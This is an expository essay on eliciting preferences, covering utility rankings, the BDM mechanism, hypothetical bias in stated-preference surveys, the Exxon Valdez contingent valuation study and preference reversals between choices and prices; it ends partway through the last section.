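# Preference elicitation: finding out what people want when they cannot say or have not decided

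## What does it mean to elicit a preference?

Preference elicitation is the practice of finding out what a person wants by asking, observing choices or helping the person think the matter through. Economists use it to put a money value on things that have no market price, such as clean air or a wetland. Doctors use it with patients who must decide between treatments, and companies use it before they launch a product. A person may be asked to choose between two options, name a price, give a rating or take part in a long interview. Eliciting preferences is difficult because people often say one thing and choose another, may give contradictory answers to two versions of the same question, and sometimes have no view until someone asks.

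### Preferences as rankings

A preference is a comparison between options, such as wanting coffee more than tea. Saying that coffee is good does not express a preference, because it doesn't compare coffee with anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they belong to a particular person, concern value rather than fact, and compare one option with another. The comparison takes everything into account, so a person who loves the taste of coffee but sleeps badly after it may well prefer tea.

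Suppose that Ana can have coffee, tea or juice. Her preference relation is the set of her comparisons between each pair of drinks. Economists usually assume that it is complete, meaning that for every pair, she either prefers one drink to the other or is indifferent between them. They also assume that it is transitive, meaning that if she finds coffee at least as good as tea, and tea at least as good as juice, then she finds coffee at least as good as juice.

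Given both assumptions and a finite list of options, we can always write the ranking as numbers. A utility function u gives each option a number such that Ana prefers X to Y exactly when u(X) > u(Y). If she ranks coffee first and juice last, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and 1, because only their order matters. Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, but the modern function only summarises a ranking.

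Asking people about gambles can reveal more than the order of their preferences. If we set u(coffee) = 1 and u(juice) = 0, we can ask Ana what chance of coffee, with juice otherwise, she would find exactly as good as tea for certain. If she answers 70 percent, then u(tea) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so tea is closer to coffee than to juice on this scale. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, developed this approach, which needs further assumptions about how people weigh probabilities.

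The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap to a stamp she likes better. She takes A to a dealer and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has A again and is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. But some failures of transitivity are reasonable. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a person who dislikes sugar is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she prefers the first cup to the last. Completeness is open to doubt too, since a person may be unable to rank two options and yet not be indifferent between them.

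### Choices and statements

Nobody can see a ranking directly. The economist Paul Samuelson, in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), complained that his colleagues had given up utility as a psychological quantity but still relied on traces of it. He proposed to start from choices alone. Ten years later he described the consumer as a guinea pig who reveals his pattern of preferences by what he does in the market, "if there is such a consistent pattern".

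An observer can check this condition. Suppose coffee costs $2 a cup and tea $1, and Ana spends $10 on four coffees and two teas. Two coffees and six teas would also have cost $10, so her purchase reveals that she likes the first bundle at least as well as the second. The next week coffee costs $1 and tea $2, and she spends $14 on two coffees and six teas, though the earlier bundle would have cost only $8. She has now chosen each bundle when she could have bought the other. If she prefers more to less, no single ranking explains both purchases. She has broken a rule that economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference.

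A purchase is strong evidence of what the buyer wants because it costs her something, but it still needs interpreting. A polite dinner guest might decline the last apple in the bowl but take it if there were also an orange. She consistently wants to eat fruit without taking the last piece, but her choices look inconsistent because adding an orange she does not want should not make her want the apple. Choices also depend on beliefs, as when a student chooses a degree based on what she expects it to lead to. And there are preferences that no choice can express, such as a preference for winning one lottery prize over another.

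The alternative is to ask people what they prefer or would do. Their answers are called stated preferences, and they can cover goods that have no market. The obvious weakness is that an answer may have no consequences for the person who gives it. Samuelson's programme would have defined preference as choice, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that economists have largely not gone that far and that a psychological interpretation now seems to dominate. On that interpretation, purchases and answers are both evidence about a state of mind.

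### Why the method should not matter

If choices, prices and ratings are all evidence about one ranking, they should agree. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic call this assumption procedure invariance, meaning that logically equivalent ways of assessing a preference should give the same order. They compare this to weighing. To find the heavier of two stones, one can put them on opposite sides of a pan balance, or weigh each separately and compare the readings. Both methods give the same order because each stone has a weight that does not depend on the instrument.

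All measurement of preference relies on this assumption, including studies that use only one method. A researcher who collects prices and concludes that people prefer lamp A to lamp B is predicting that they would also choose A over B. Without procedure invariance, she has found only that people name a higher price for A when asked for one. Psychologists have observed since 1971 that some people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other, which violates the assumption.

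### Getting an honest price

Researchers like prices because a single price summarizes many choices. A person's willingness to pay for something is the most she would give to get it. Her willingness to accept is the least she would take to give it up, or to put up with something unpleasant such as noise. If Ana's willingness to pay for a lamp is $30, she prefers the lamp to any smaller sum, and any larger sum to the lamp.

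However, asking Ana for that number can give her a reason to understate it. Suppose the seller has a secret minimum price, equally likely to be anything from $0 to $60, and Ana gets the lamp at her own bid if the bid reaches the minimum. A bid of b dollars succeeds with probability b/60, and she gains 30 − b dollars if it does. Her expected gain is b(30 − b)/60, which is largest at b = 15, half of what the lamp is worth to her. The blog Healthcare Economist starts from the same halving, in auctions where the winner pays his own bid, to explain why researchers needed a better method.

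The remedy comes from Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), *Measuring utility by a single‐response sequential method*, and is called BDM after their initials. Under BDM, the price a person names does not set the price she pays. In the version for buyers, Ana names a price for the lamp, and a random device then draws another. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she buys the lamp at the drawn price. If it is higher, she doesn't buy the lamp. The table shows her gain or loss if the lamp is worth $30 to her.

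| Drawn price | Ana names $20 | Ana names $30 | Ana names $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | buys, gains $15 | buys, gains $15 | buys, gains $15 |
| $25 | no purchase, $0 | buys, gains $5 | buys, gains $5 |
| $35 | no purchase, $0 | no purchase, $0 | buys, loses $5 |
| $45 | no purchase, $0 | no purchase, $0 | no purchase, $0 |

If she names $40 instead of $30, the outcome changes only when the drawn price falls between the two, and she then pays more than the lamp is worth to her. At $35, for example, she loses $5. If she names $20, the outcome changes only when the price falls between $20 and $30, and she then misses a worthwhile purchase. At $25, she forgoes a gain of $5. She never does better by naming a price other than $30. Economists call a procedure incentive compatible when, as here, a truthful answer is the respondent's best strategy. The same reasoning applies to a seller, who names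 the least she would take for the lamp and sells at the drawn price if it is at least that high.

The incentive is weaker than it may look from the table. If every price from $0 to $60 is equally likely, Ana gains $7.50 on average by stating her true value and about $6.67 if she misses it by $10 in either direction, a difference of 83 cents. The expected loss grows with the square of the error, so missing by $5 costs her only about 21 cents. Someone who knows roughly what the lamp is worth to her has little financial reason to work out the exact figure.

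### Four reasons why an answer may mislead

BDM deals with people who know what they want and have a motive to hide it. A haggling buyer understates the most she would pay, and a resident who hopes the city will build a park at other people's expense overstates what it is worth to her. Incentives can get people to reveal these concealed preferences if the reward for honesty outweighs the motive for hiding them. A few dollars may not persuade someone to admit to an embarrassing taste.

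Ana may also be misinformed. If she thinks the lamp is brass but it is painted tin, $30 is her honest answer, but she will regret it. Having money at stake may prompt her to read the label, but it won't help if she has no way of finding out what the lamp is made of.

Other preferences are tacit, meaning that a person consistently favours some options but cannot put the tendency into words. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was recognising a face. People can pick out an acquaintance from a crowd of thousands, but most could not say which features they used. Polanyi was writing about knowledge, but preferences can be tacit in the same way. A flat-hunter turns down one place after another without being able to say why, and a friend eventually notices that all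 of them faced a busy road. Paying her to describe her ideal flat would not have revealed this, but her choices did, so a procedure that offers real choices may measure a tacit preference that an interview misses.

Finally, the preference may be unformed. Someone asked what she would pay to protect a marsh she has never heard of can give a number even though she may have no preference for it to reflect. She may think harder about her answer if real money is at stake, but honesty cannot reveal a preference she has not yet formed.

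Tacit and unformed preferences are easy to confuse because in both cases the person says she does not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps separate them by distinguishing gaps in a ranking that reflection or observation can fill in exactly one way from gaps that a person could fill in several ways. The flat-hunter's gap is plausibly the first kind. If so, her choices should be consistent however the agent arranges the viewings. There is no such reason to expect consistency in the case of the marsh.

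Experiments with BDM suggest that this last difficulty arises in practice. The range from which the random device draws its prices should not affect what anyone says, since the truthful answer is best whatever the range. Yet *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports that the upper limit of the range tends to influence the selling prices that people state. It adds that experimenters have often been confident enough to tell participants that the truth is in their interest. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* describes a growing body of similar findings for willingness to pay. It adopts an interpretation from the literature that participants' preferences depend on context and that the mechanism itself temporarily shifts them. Some participants may instead have misunderstood the rules, but concealment explains little here because they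 had nothing to gain by lying.

### Reading off or building

The best-known account of how people might form preferences when asked is the psychologist Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995). Slovic argued that people facing important, complex or unfamiliar decisions construct their preferences on the spot, using whatever shortcuts the task suggests. Economic theory, as he describes it, assumes instead that people already have a complete ranking of the options and choose the highest. The shortcuts people use may include adjusting from a number in view, judging by the most important feature alone, or ignoring whatever the options have in common. A request for a price suggests different shortcuts from a request for a choice, so the form of the question partly determines the answer.

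Slovic opened the essay with a baseball joke that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, a second calls them as they are, and a third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". For the first umpire, a value is like body temperature, which people can read, possibly with some error. For the second, it is like the multiplication table, which people simply know. Both views assume that preferences exist before the question is asked. Slovic sided with the third umpire because two decades of experiments had found that equivalent procedures produced different preference orders. He also quoted the psychologist David Krantz, who suspected that people have too many incommensurable goals for there to be any single quantity they could maximise.

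Disagreement between procedures does not by itself show that people lack existing preferences, since two faulty scales can also give different readings of the same weight. If people retrieve existing preferences, however badly, then correcting for the known bias of each method should bring the answers together, and practice should move a person towards the same ranking whichever question she met first. If people build their preferences as they answer, two questions can lead the same person to different rankings, and she may go on to defend whichever one she reached.

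## Do people pay for what they say they would pay for?

People usually pay less than they say they would, a gap economists call hypothetical bias. A shop can correct for it by looking at its sales. But a government that wants to know how much the public values a clean coastline may have only a survey, because nobody sells clean coastlines.

### The same good offered twice

In the early 1990s the economists Ronald Cummings, Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström showed people an electric juicer and named a price. They asked some participants whether they would buy it and let others buy it on the spot. About four in ten of the first group said yes, and about one in ten of the second group bought a juicer. The real offer is a good benchmark because, as under BDM, a false answer leaves the participant worse off, whereas a careless or generous answer to the hypothetical question has no consequences.

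An experiment on two Montana rivers suggests that hypothetical questions inflate total contributions mainly by increasing the number of people who say yes, rather than the amount each person offers. John Duffield and David Patterson asked for contributions to a conservation group that would keep enough water in the rivers for two rare species of fish to spawn. They asked one sample how much it would give and a parallel sample for actual cash. According to *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993), more people replied and offered to contribute when the request was hypothetical, but the typical contribution was about the same size in both groups. Suppose 30 of 100 people promise $20 in the first group and 10 of 100 pay $20 in the second. The average per person asked is three times as high in the first group, $6 against $2, even though each contribution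 is $20 in both.

In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) reviewed surveys in which people choose between options that differ in several features. Many of the studies overstated how often people would buy anything at all, and therefore how much they would pay in total, but got the trade-offs between features about right. Such a survey might exaggerate demand for electric cars but still measure fairly well how much buyers would pay for a longer range.

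### How large the gap is

In the best-known early estimate, people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. The estimate comes from *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001), which pooled 29 experimental studies.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, thought a few outliers had distorted List and Gallet's results. Two observations, both from one study of willingness to accept, had ratios at least 17 times the mean of the other willingness-to-accept observations. That study had also collected hypothetical and real values by different methods, so its ratios mixed the effect of the method with hypothetical bias. Murphy and colleagues kept only studies that measured willingness to pay in money and used the same method for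 both values, which left 28 studies with 83 comparisons. The mean ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 2.60, but the median was 1.35.

The mean and median differ because the ratio of stated to actual payment cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit. The lowest in the sample was 0.76 and the highest about 25. Five studies with ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.6 and 8 would have a median of 1.35 and a mean of 2.63, almost entirely because of the last one. Small real payments make such outliers likely, since a person who says $10 and pays 40 cents produces a ratio of 25. The median is therefore the better guide to a typical study, though someone with only one survey can't tell whether hers is typical.

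Murphy and colleagues also found that the bias grew with the amount stated. Their model predicts almost no bias at $10, but a ratio of stated to actual payment of 1.5 at $21.50 and 2 at $32.50. Some of this increase would appear even if people were no more prone to exaggerate about larger sums, because exaggerating itself raises the stated amount.

Later reviews have more data and reach similar figures. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) used 131 studies. It found that people said they would pay almost twice what they actually paid, according to *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018). Hu told Crane that even this could be too low, because the "real" purchases also took place in experiments. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) collected 462 comparisons from 87 studies and found a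 mean ratio of stated to actual payments of 2.11 and a median of 1.41. Kanya and colleagues (2019) found an average ratio of 3.2 across the studies they reviewed, but 1.79 when they pooled the results statistically. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) analysed 77 studies of consumer goods. Haghani and colleagues report the resulting estimate as a factor of 1.2, the lowest of any meta-analysis that Haghani and colleagues cite.

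Selling may be different. In *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, Penn and Hu (2021) asked one group the least they would take for a container of honey in a hypothetical sale, and another group the least they would take in a sale for real money. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

The kind of good may matter too. Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter compared contributions to a wildlife campaign with choices about a voucher, and found hypothetical bias only in the wildlife contributions. They suggested that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous, and that a survey lets them do so for free. On this view, even real donations in an experiment may exceed what participants would give for the cause alone, since donating also helps them think well of themselves. But the difference between kinds of goods is less clear across studies. Atozou and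 colleagues report median ratios of 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones, and earlier meta-analyses disagree about which kind shows more bias.

### Putting a price on the Exxon Valdez spill

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Fishermen could show how much smaller their catch was, but many Americans who would never visit Alaska may also have lost something they cared about. Economists call the value people place on things they don't use "passive use value". It is hard to infer from behaviour, because these people had not done anything that an economist could observe.

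Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people what they would pay for a public good. It is called contingent because the answers depend on the scenario the interviewer describes. When the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, economists had completed only two nationally prominent studies of this kind, both about water quality, according to *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (Desvousges et al., 2010). Later that year a federal court ruled that the public could claim compensation for lost passive use, and the State of Alaska commissioned such a survey for its case against Exxon.

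Carson, Mitchell and colleagues spent 18 months developing the questionnaire for their survey on the Exxon Valdez oil spill, using six focus groups and four pilot surveys (*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, 2003). Interviewers then visited a random national sample of about 1,600 homes, and three quarters of the eligible households took part. The interviewers spent almost half of each 40-minute interview explaining the situation with maps and photographs. They told respondents that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that no species was in danger of extinction, and that scientists expected the populations to recover within three to five years. When the researchers had no other reason to prefer one design to another, they chose the one more likely to produce a low estimate of what people would pay. For example, they showed no pictures of oiled birds.

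The interviewer next described a way to prevent a second spill. For ten years, until all tankers had double hulls, two large Coast Guard ships would escort each tanker through the Sound and contain the oil if there was an accident. Oil companies would pay part of the cost, and each household would pay a one-time federal tax. The interviewer gave some respectable reasons for voting against the plan, such as having more important uses for the money. The interviewer then asked whether the respondent would vote for it at one of four prices, which the researchers assigned at random.

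| One-time tax | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

A single vote shows only whether a household's willingness to pay is above or below one price. To narrow the range, interviewers asked a second question, at a higher price after a yes and a lower one after a no. A household that accepted $30 but refused $60, for example, would pay some amount between the two. Carson and colleagues then calculated a minimum for the average by counting each household at the lowest amount its votes allowed. About 29 percent counted as $0, 3 percent as $5, 15 percent as $10, 16 percent as $30, 16 percent as $60, 13 percent as $120 and 9 percent as $250, for an average of $53.60. When they fitted a smooth curve instead, the median was $30 and the mean $97.

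The median and the mean give very different totals. The median is the tax at which the plan would just win a majority. Multiplied by roughly 90 million households, it comes to a little under $3 billion, the figure people usually quote. The mean, which economists would ordinarily use to calculate a total value, gives almost $9 billion. It depends heavily on the few households that would pay large sums, and how much they would pay is hard to estimate from the survey because nobody heard a price above $250. A study by Jerry Hausman, Gregory Leonard and Daniel McFadden put the lost recreation in the Sound at about $4 million, so nearly the whole claim rested on passive use, and on whether one believed the survey. Exxon settled, so no court had to decide whether to accept the survey's estimate.

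### What the NOAA panel decided

The oil industry did not believe it, and after the settlement Exxon and the American Petroleum Institute hired a consulting firm to commission research on contingent valuation, according to an article in the magazine Choices (1993). Meanwhile, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for assessing the damage from future spills, and it asked a panel led by two Nobel laureates, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether the method was reliable enough to use.

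The panel took several objections seriously. The Montana study and others like it suggested that the method overstates what people will actually pay, and researchers had rarely reminded people of their budgets or of the other things they might want to protect. Nobody has a reliable intuition about totals that often exceed $1 billion, so the panel was not persuaded by the complaint that they were too big to believe. It was more worried that people's answers could add up to more than they have. An average household may say that it would pay $50 to prevent one spill, but it would run out of money if it paid $50 for every spill, polluted well and smoggy view in the country.

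Even so, the panel concluded that a careful study could provide useful information and be a reasonable starting point for a court. It set demanding rules for such studies. Researchers should draw a random sample, keep refusals low, pretest thoroughly and preferably interview people face to face. They should describe the programme accurately, check that respondents understood and accepted the description, and remind them of their budgets and of substitutes. They should also ask about willingness to pay rather than willingness to accept. Willingness to accept is conceptually closer to compensation for a loss, but the panel thought people were likely to exaggerate the amount they would demand.

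Above all, they should put the question as a vote on a tax. People rarely have to put a dollar value on a public good, and someone who wants to make a point can name a huge sum without having to pay it. Voting on taxes is familiar, and respondents have no strategic reason to vote against their own preferences. The Alaska survey already met most of these standards. But following them is expensive, and Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) point out that a single yes or no per person gives so little information that the estimates can be imprecise. As a cruder safeguard, NOAA also proposed in 1994 to halve the stated values unless researchers could justify a different correction.

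### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The panel thought the most damaging evidence was that people's answers barely changed with scope, meaning the quantity of the good. In a study funded by Exxon, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta what they would pay to put nets over oil-filled ponds to keep migrating birds from landing in them and dying. They told one group that this would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Daniel Kahneman had found that people said they would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region.

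It would be strange for the first 2,000 birds to be worth $80 and the next 198,000 almost nothing, even though each extra bird might well be worth less than the last. Critics concluded that people were offering to pay for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, which is the same however many birds are involved. If so, the survey measures approval of the environment in general, and multiplying the answer by the number of households does not give the value of saving the birds.

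Defenders of the method had several objections to the bird study. The questionnaire also described the 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and the 200,000 as "about 2%", so a shopper who went by the percentages would have seen two very small numbers. The study used a short questionnaire in shopping malls and asked people directly for an amount of money, a type of question the NOAA panel came to regard as the least reliable. In 1997, Richard Carson reviewed more than 30 studies and found that in the large majority, people offered significantly more for more of the good. In one, Australians said they would pay more to keep a mine away from Kakadu National Park if the interviewer described the likely damage as severe.

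The most ambitious scope test since then followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, when a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico leaked for almost three months. Richard Bishop and colleagues, including Carson and John List, asked a national sample to vote on a one-time tax to prevent another spill from causing the same damage in the next 15 years. They told some respondents about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, and told others about these injuries plus harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, young fish and sea turtles. The average household would pay at least $136 to prevent the shorter list of injuries and at least $153 to prevent the longer one. The second figure implies a national total of $17.2 billion. BP had already agreed in 2016 to pay up to $8.8 billion for the harm to natural resources, so again no court had to rule on the estimate.

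These respondents did offer more when the list also included dolphins, corals, fish and turtles, but only 12 or 13 percent more. Nobody knows what the right increase would have been. The economist Peter Diamond proposed a stricter test that avoids this problem by comparing answers with each other. Researchers ask one group what it would pay for programme A, a second group what it would pay for B if it had already paid for A, and a third what it would pay for both together. Apart from small effects of having less money left, the first two amounts should add up to the third. Desvousges and colleagues later ran such a test with a questionnaire that had passed an ordinary scope test, and the first two amounts added up to far more than the third, a result that is hard to attribute to hurried interviews in a shopping mall.

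### Getting more honest answers

The simplest remedy for hypothetical bias is a warning, which economists call cheap talk. The researcher first explains that people often say they would pay more than they really would, and asks respondents not to do that. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, pooled 67 studies and found that a warning lowers stated values by about 20 percent. Crane's report on their earlier meta-analysis gives a reduction of 41 percent, but that is a reduction in the gap between stated and real spending, so the two results are compatible. If people say they would pay $200 but would really pay $100, a 20 percent cut lowers their answer to $160 and closes 40 percent of the gap.

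Penn and Hu also found that warnings work better for public goods, when combined with other remedies, and when there was more bias to begin with. This would explain why some researchers had seen no effect. But warnings also reach people who were about to answer accurately, and who may now lower their answers.

Researchers can also ask people who say yes how sure they are, often on a scale from one to ten, and count doubtful yeses as noes. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say yes, and 25 of them rate their certainty at ten, 15 at eight or nine, and 20 lower. A cutoff of eight leaves 40 yeses, and a cutoff of ten leaves 25. If 35 of these people would really pay, the first cutoff corrects too little and the second too much.

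Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found that adjusting answers this way works better than cheap talk and can remove the bias completely or overcorrect it. In their 2018 data, it closed 99 percent of the gap between stated and real payments. The method's usefulness is limited because the best certainty cutoff is clear only when researchers already have real payments to compare with, so in a survey about an oil spill they must borrow a cutoff from studies of other goods.

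In 2007, the economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued instead that the important distinction is whether respondents think their answers have consequences. Suppose a household values the escort ships at v dollars, would have to pay a tax of t dollars, and raises the chance of the plan going ahead by p if it votes yes. Voting yes instead of no changes its expected gain by p(v − t), which is positive if the ships are worth more to it than the tax and negative if they are worth less, however small p is. The household therefore does best by voting honestly, as with the BDM mechanism, even though nobody pays when they vote. If p is zero, no answer is better than any other, and economic theory doesn't predict which one people will give.

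The argument depends on the tax being compulsory. If a charity asks people whether they would donate to a project, a yes may encourage it to go ahead, and those who said yes can still decline to give later. Anyone who likes the project at all therefore has a reason to say yes, and later a reason to let others pay. Companies that ask about a new product get inflated answers for much the same reason, since shoppers want the option of buying it. This helps to explain the results from Montana, but it also raises a doubt about using donations as the benchmark for what people would really pay. As Haghani and colleagues note, choice experiments about public goods have nearly always done so. If people give less than the good is worth to them because they hope that others will pay, some of the measured "bias" arises because donations understate the good's value to them.

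The evidence so far is encouraging but thin. Christian Vossler, Maurice Doyon and Daniel Rondeau compared hypothetical and binding votes on a public good and concluded that surveys can elicit truthful answers from people who think they have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. Crane reports that stressing the importance of honest answers closed 95 percent of the gap in Penn and Hu's data, though Carson and Groves had a stricter treatment in mind. Only 17 of the 463 observations that Atozou and colleagues list involved an explicit question about consequences. Researchers also do not choose at random who believes that a survey matters. Believers may trust the government more, or care more about the good, and so differ from sceptics in what they would really pay.

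Overall, the remedies seem to help. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median ratio was 1.08 among studies that used a remedy and 1.58 among those that did not. Some of that difference could be because the studies that used a remedy were better in general. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues recommend using at least one remedy in every choice experiment. They also found that only 2.7 percent of publications on choice experiments had any link to hypothetical bias or to the wider question of whether the results hold outside the survey.

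### Hausman against Carson

In 2012 Hausman and Carson set out their cases side by side in the same journal, Hausman in an article subtitled "From Dubious to Hopeless". Hausman had edited a volume of critical papers from a conference that Exxon sponsored, and Carson had led the survey for Alaska.

Hausman's first complaint was that people overstate what they would pay and that nobody has a theory for working out the right correction. Dividing by two, or picking a certainty cutoff, is guesswork when the true value is unknown. He also expected willingness to pay and willingness to accept to be close for a good that takes up a small part of a person's income, yet in surveys people often demand several times what they would pay. A court that wants to compensate the public then has two very different numbers and no good reason to choose either. He gave most weight to scope. He thought people were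 making up an answer during the interview if they would pay about the same for a little as for a lot, or if their values for the parts did not add up to their value for the whole. He thought a government would do better with no number than with one from these surveys, and that it should rely on experts to judge what a policy is worth.

Carson replied that surveys do well where they can be checked. In 1996 he and his colleagues had compared 616 pairs of estimates for the same goods, one from a survey and one from people's behaviour, such as how far they travelled to go fishing. On average the survey figure was 0.89 of the behavioural one, so if anything it was too low. Robert Johnston later surveyed a Rhode Island community about a plan to supply public water before residents held a binding vote on it, and found no significant difference between the survey and the result. Michael Hanemann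 had shown that standard theory allows a very large gap between what people would pay for a good and what they would accept to give it up when the good has no close substitute, which is true of Prince William Sound. Carson also thought it unfair to judge the method by its cheapest surveys. He added that when a cost-benefit analysis has no figure for a benefit, officials in practice count it as zero, which is probably a worse estimate than a survey would give.

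Carson has the stronger argument on hypothetical bias. The median overstatement is modest, and it is smaller still when researchers ask about a compulsory payment and respondents think their answers matter. But his evidence from behaviour is weaker than it looks. Murphy and colleagues caution that estimates from travel and house prices contain a lot of unexplained variation, so a survey that matches them may still be wrong. These checks also cover goods that people use or vote on, where surveys are least needed. Applying the results to passive use requires assuming that people answer the same way about a coast they will never see.

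Hausman's objection about scope is stronger. Making an answer consequential encourages people to be honest, but that doesn't help if they haven't formed a preference. Few of the people in Alaska's survey can have had a settled view about the seabirds of Prince William Sound before the interviewer showed them maps and photographs. They may well have meant to pay the $30 they voted for, but they might have voted differently if the interviewer had described the birds in another way.

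## Why do people choose one option and put a higher price on the other?

Few people have a settled view about Alaskan seabirds, so it is not very surprising if their answers depend on how an interviewer describes the birds. But people also contradict themselves about simple gambles with known odds and cash prizes. They choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, and it happens even when people play for real money. It violates procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent questions reveal the same ranking.

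### The safer bet and the long shot

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average. After an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price they would accept for it.

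The students chose the safer bet about half the time. But 127 of them put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. By contrast, 144 students never chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safer bet. The students also marked how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and their preferences were just as strong when their prices later contradicted their choices.

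Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted this result. In earlier work, they had found that people's choices depended mostly on the odds, while their prices depended mostly on the amounts of money. They thought that someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the prize and adjusts downwards. A $4 prize with a 99 percent chance needs almost no adjustment, but a $16 prize with a 33 percent chance needs a large one, and people adjust too little. One student defended his price for a bet by saying that it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter reminded him that he had only 7 chances in 36 of winning, he said that he had looked at the odds when choosing but not when naming a price.

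He was one of 14 students who played for real money. They made every decision three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the third. They sold their bets through BDM, a procedure in which a randomly drawn offer makes it best to state an honest price. Six made the standard reversal every time they could have, and five sometimes did.

The experimenter then told these 11 that their answers were inconsistent, and six of them changed an answer after a little persuasion. To the other five, the experimenter described a money pump like the stamp dealer's. A student who prices the long shot at $8 and the safer bet at $4 should be willing to buy the long shot for $8, swap it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and sell that back for $4. He would then have lost $4 without playing either bet. After hearing this, three of the five changed an answer, and two still insisted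 that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1973) repeated the study in a Las Vegas casino, where customers gambled with their own money, and found the same reversals, including with bets that lose money on average.

### Grether and Plott try to discredit the result

Economists had reason to hope that the psychologists had made a mistake. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They began by listing thirteen possible explanations for preference reversal.

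| Explanation | How it could produce reversals |
|---|---|
| Misspecified incentives | Participants had little or no money at stake |
| Income effects | Winnings from early bets changed their taste for risk |
| Indifference | They liked both bets equally but had to pick one |
| Strategic responses | They asked for a high price out of bargaining habit |
| Probabilities | Their sense of the odds was unstable |
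| Elimination by aspects | They discarded options by checking one feature at a time |
| Lexicographic semiorder | They looked at a second feature only if the bets were close on the first |
| Decision costs | Careful thought was not worth the effort |
| Response mode | They used one method to choose and another to set a price |
| Confusion | They misunderstood the instructions |
| Low frequency | Reversals were too rare to matter |
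| Unsophisticated participants | Psychology students were bad at such decisions |
| Psychologists as experimenters | Participants suspected a trick |

Grether and Plott's design dealt with many of these at once. They recruited students from economics and political science classes. They paid one group a fixed fee and another the outcome of a single decision picked at random at the end, so nobody could grow richer along the way. Participants could say that they did not care which bet they got, but almost nobody chose that option. To test for bargaining habits, Grether and Plott asked some people for a selling price and others for the sum of money exactly as good as the bet.

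Playing for money did not reduce reversals. When people chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 56 percent of the time if they received a fixed fee and 70 percent of the time if they played for money. When people in the money group chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet only 13 percent of the time. Asking for an equivalent sum instead of a selling price made little difference. Grether and Plott concluded that they could reject every explanation on the list except response mode, which they found unsatisfying because it makes a person's preferences depend on the question.

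Bargaining habits may still play some part. In their second experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 66 students for the most they would pay to play each bet. Sellers in the first experiment priced the long shots $3.56 above their average winnings, but these buyers priced them 4 cents below. The buyers made fewer standard reversals than the sellers, though 46 of the 66 still made them at a higher rate than the opposite reversals.

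### Circular preferences or wrong prices

Suppose Ana can choose between a 28 in 36 chance of $10 and a 3 in 36 chance of $100. She chooses the safer bet, but prices it at $7 and the long shot at $15. If both prices match what she would choose, her preferences go in a circle. She likes the safer bet more than the long shot, the long shot as much as $15, $15 more than $7, and $7 as much as the safer bet. Economists would then have to give up transitivity. If her prices do not match what she would choose, they can keep transitivity but must give up procedure invariance.

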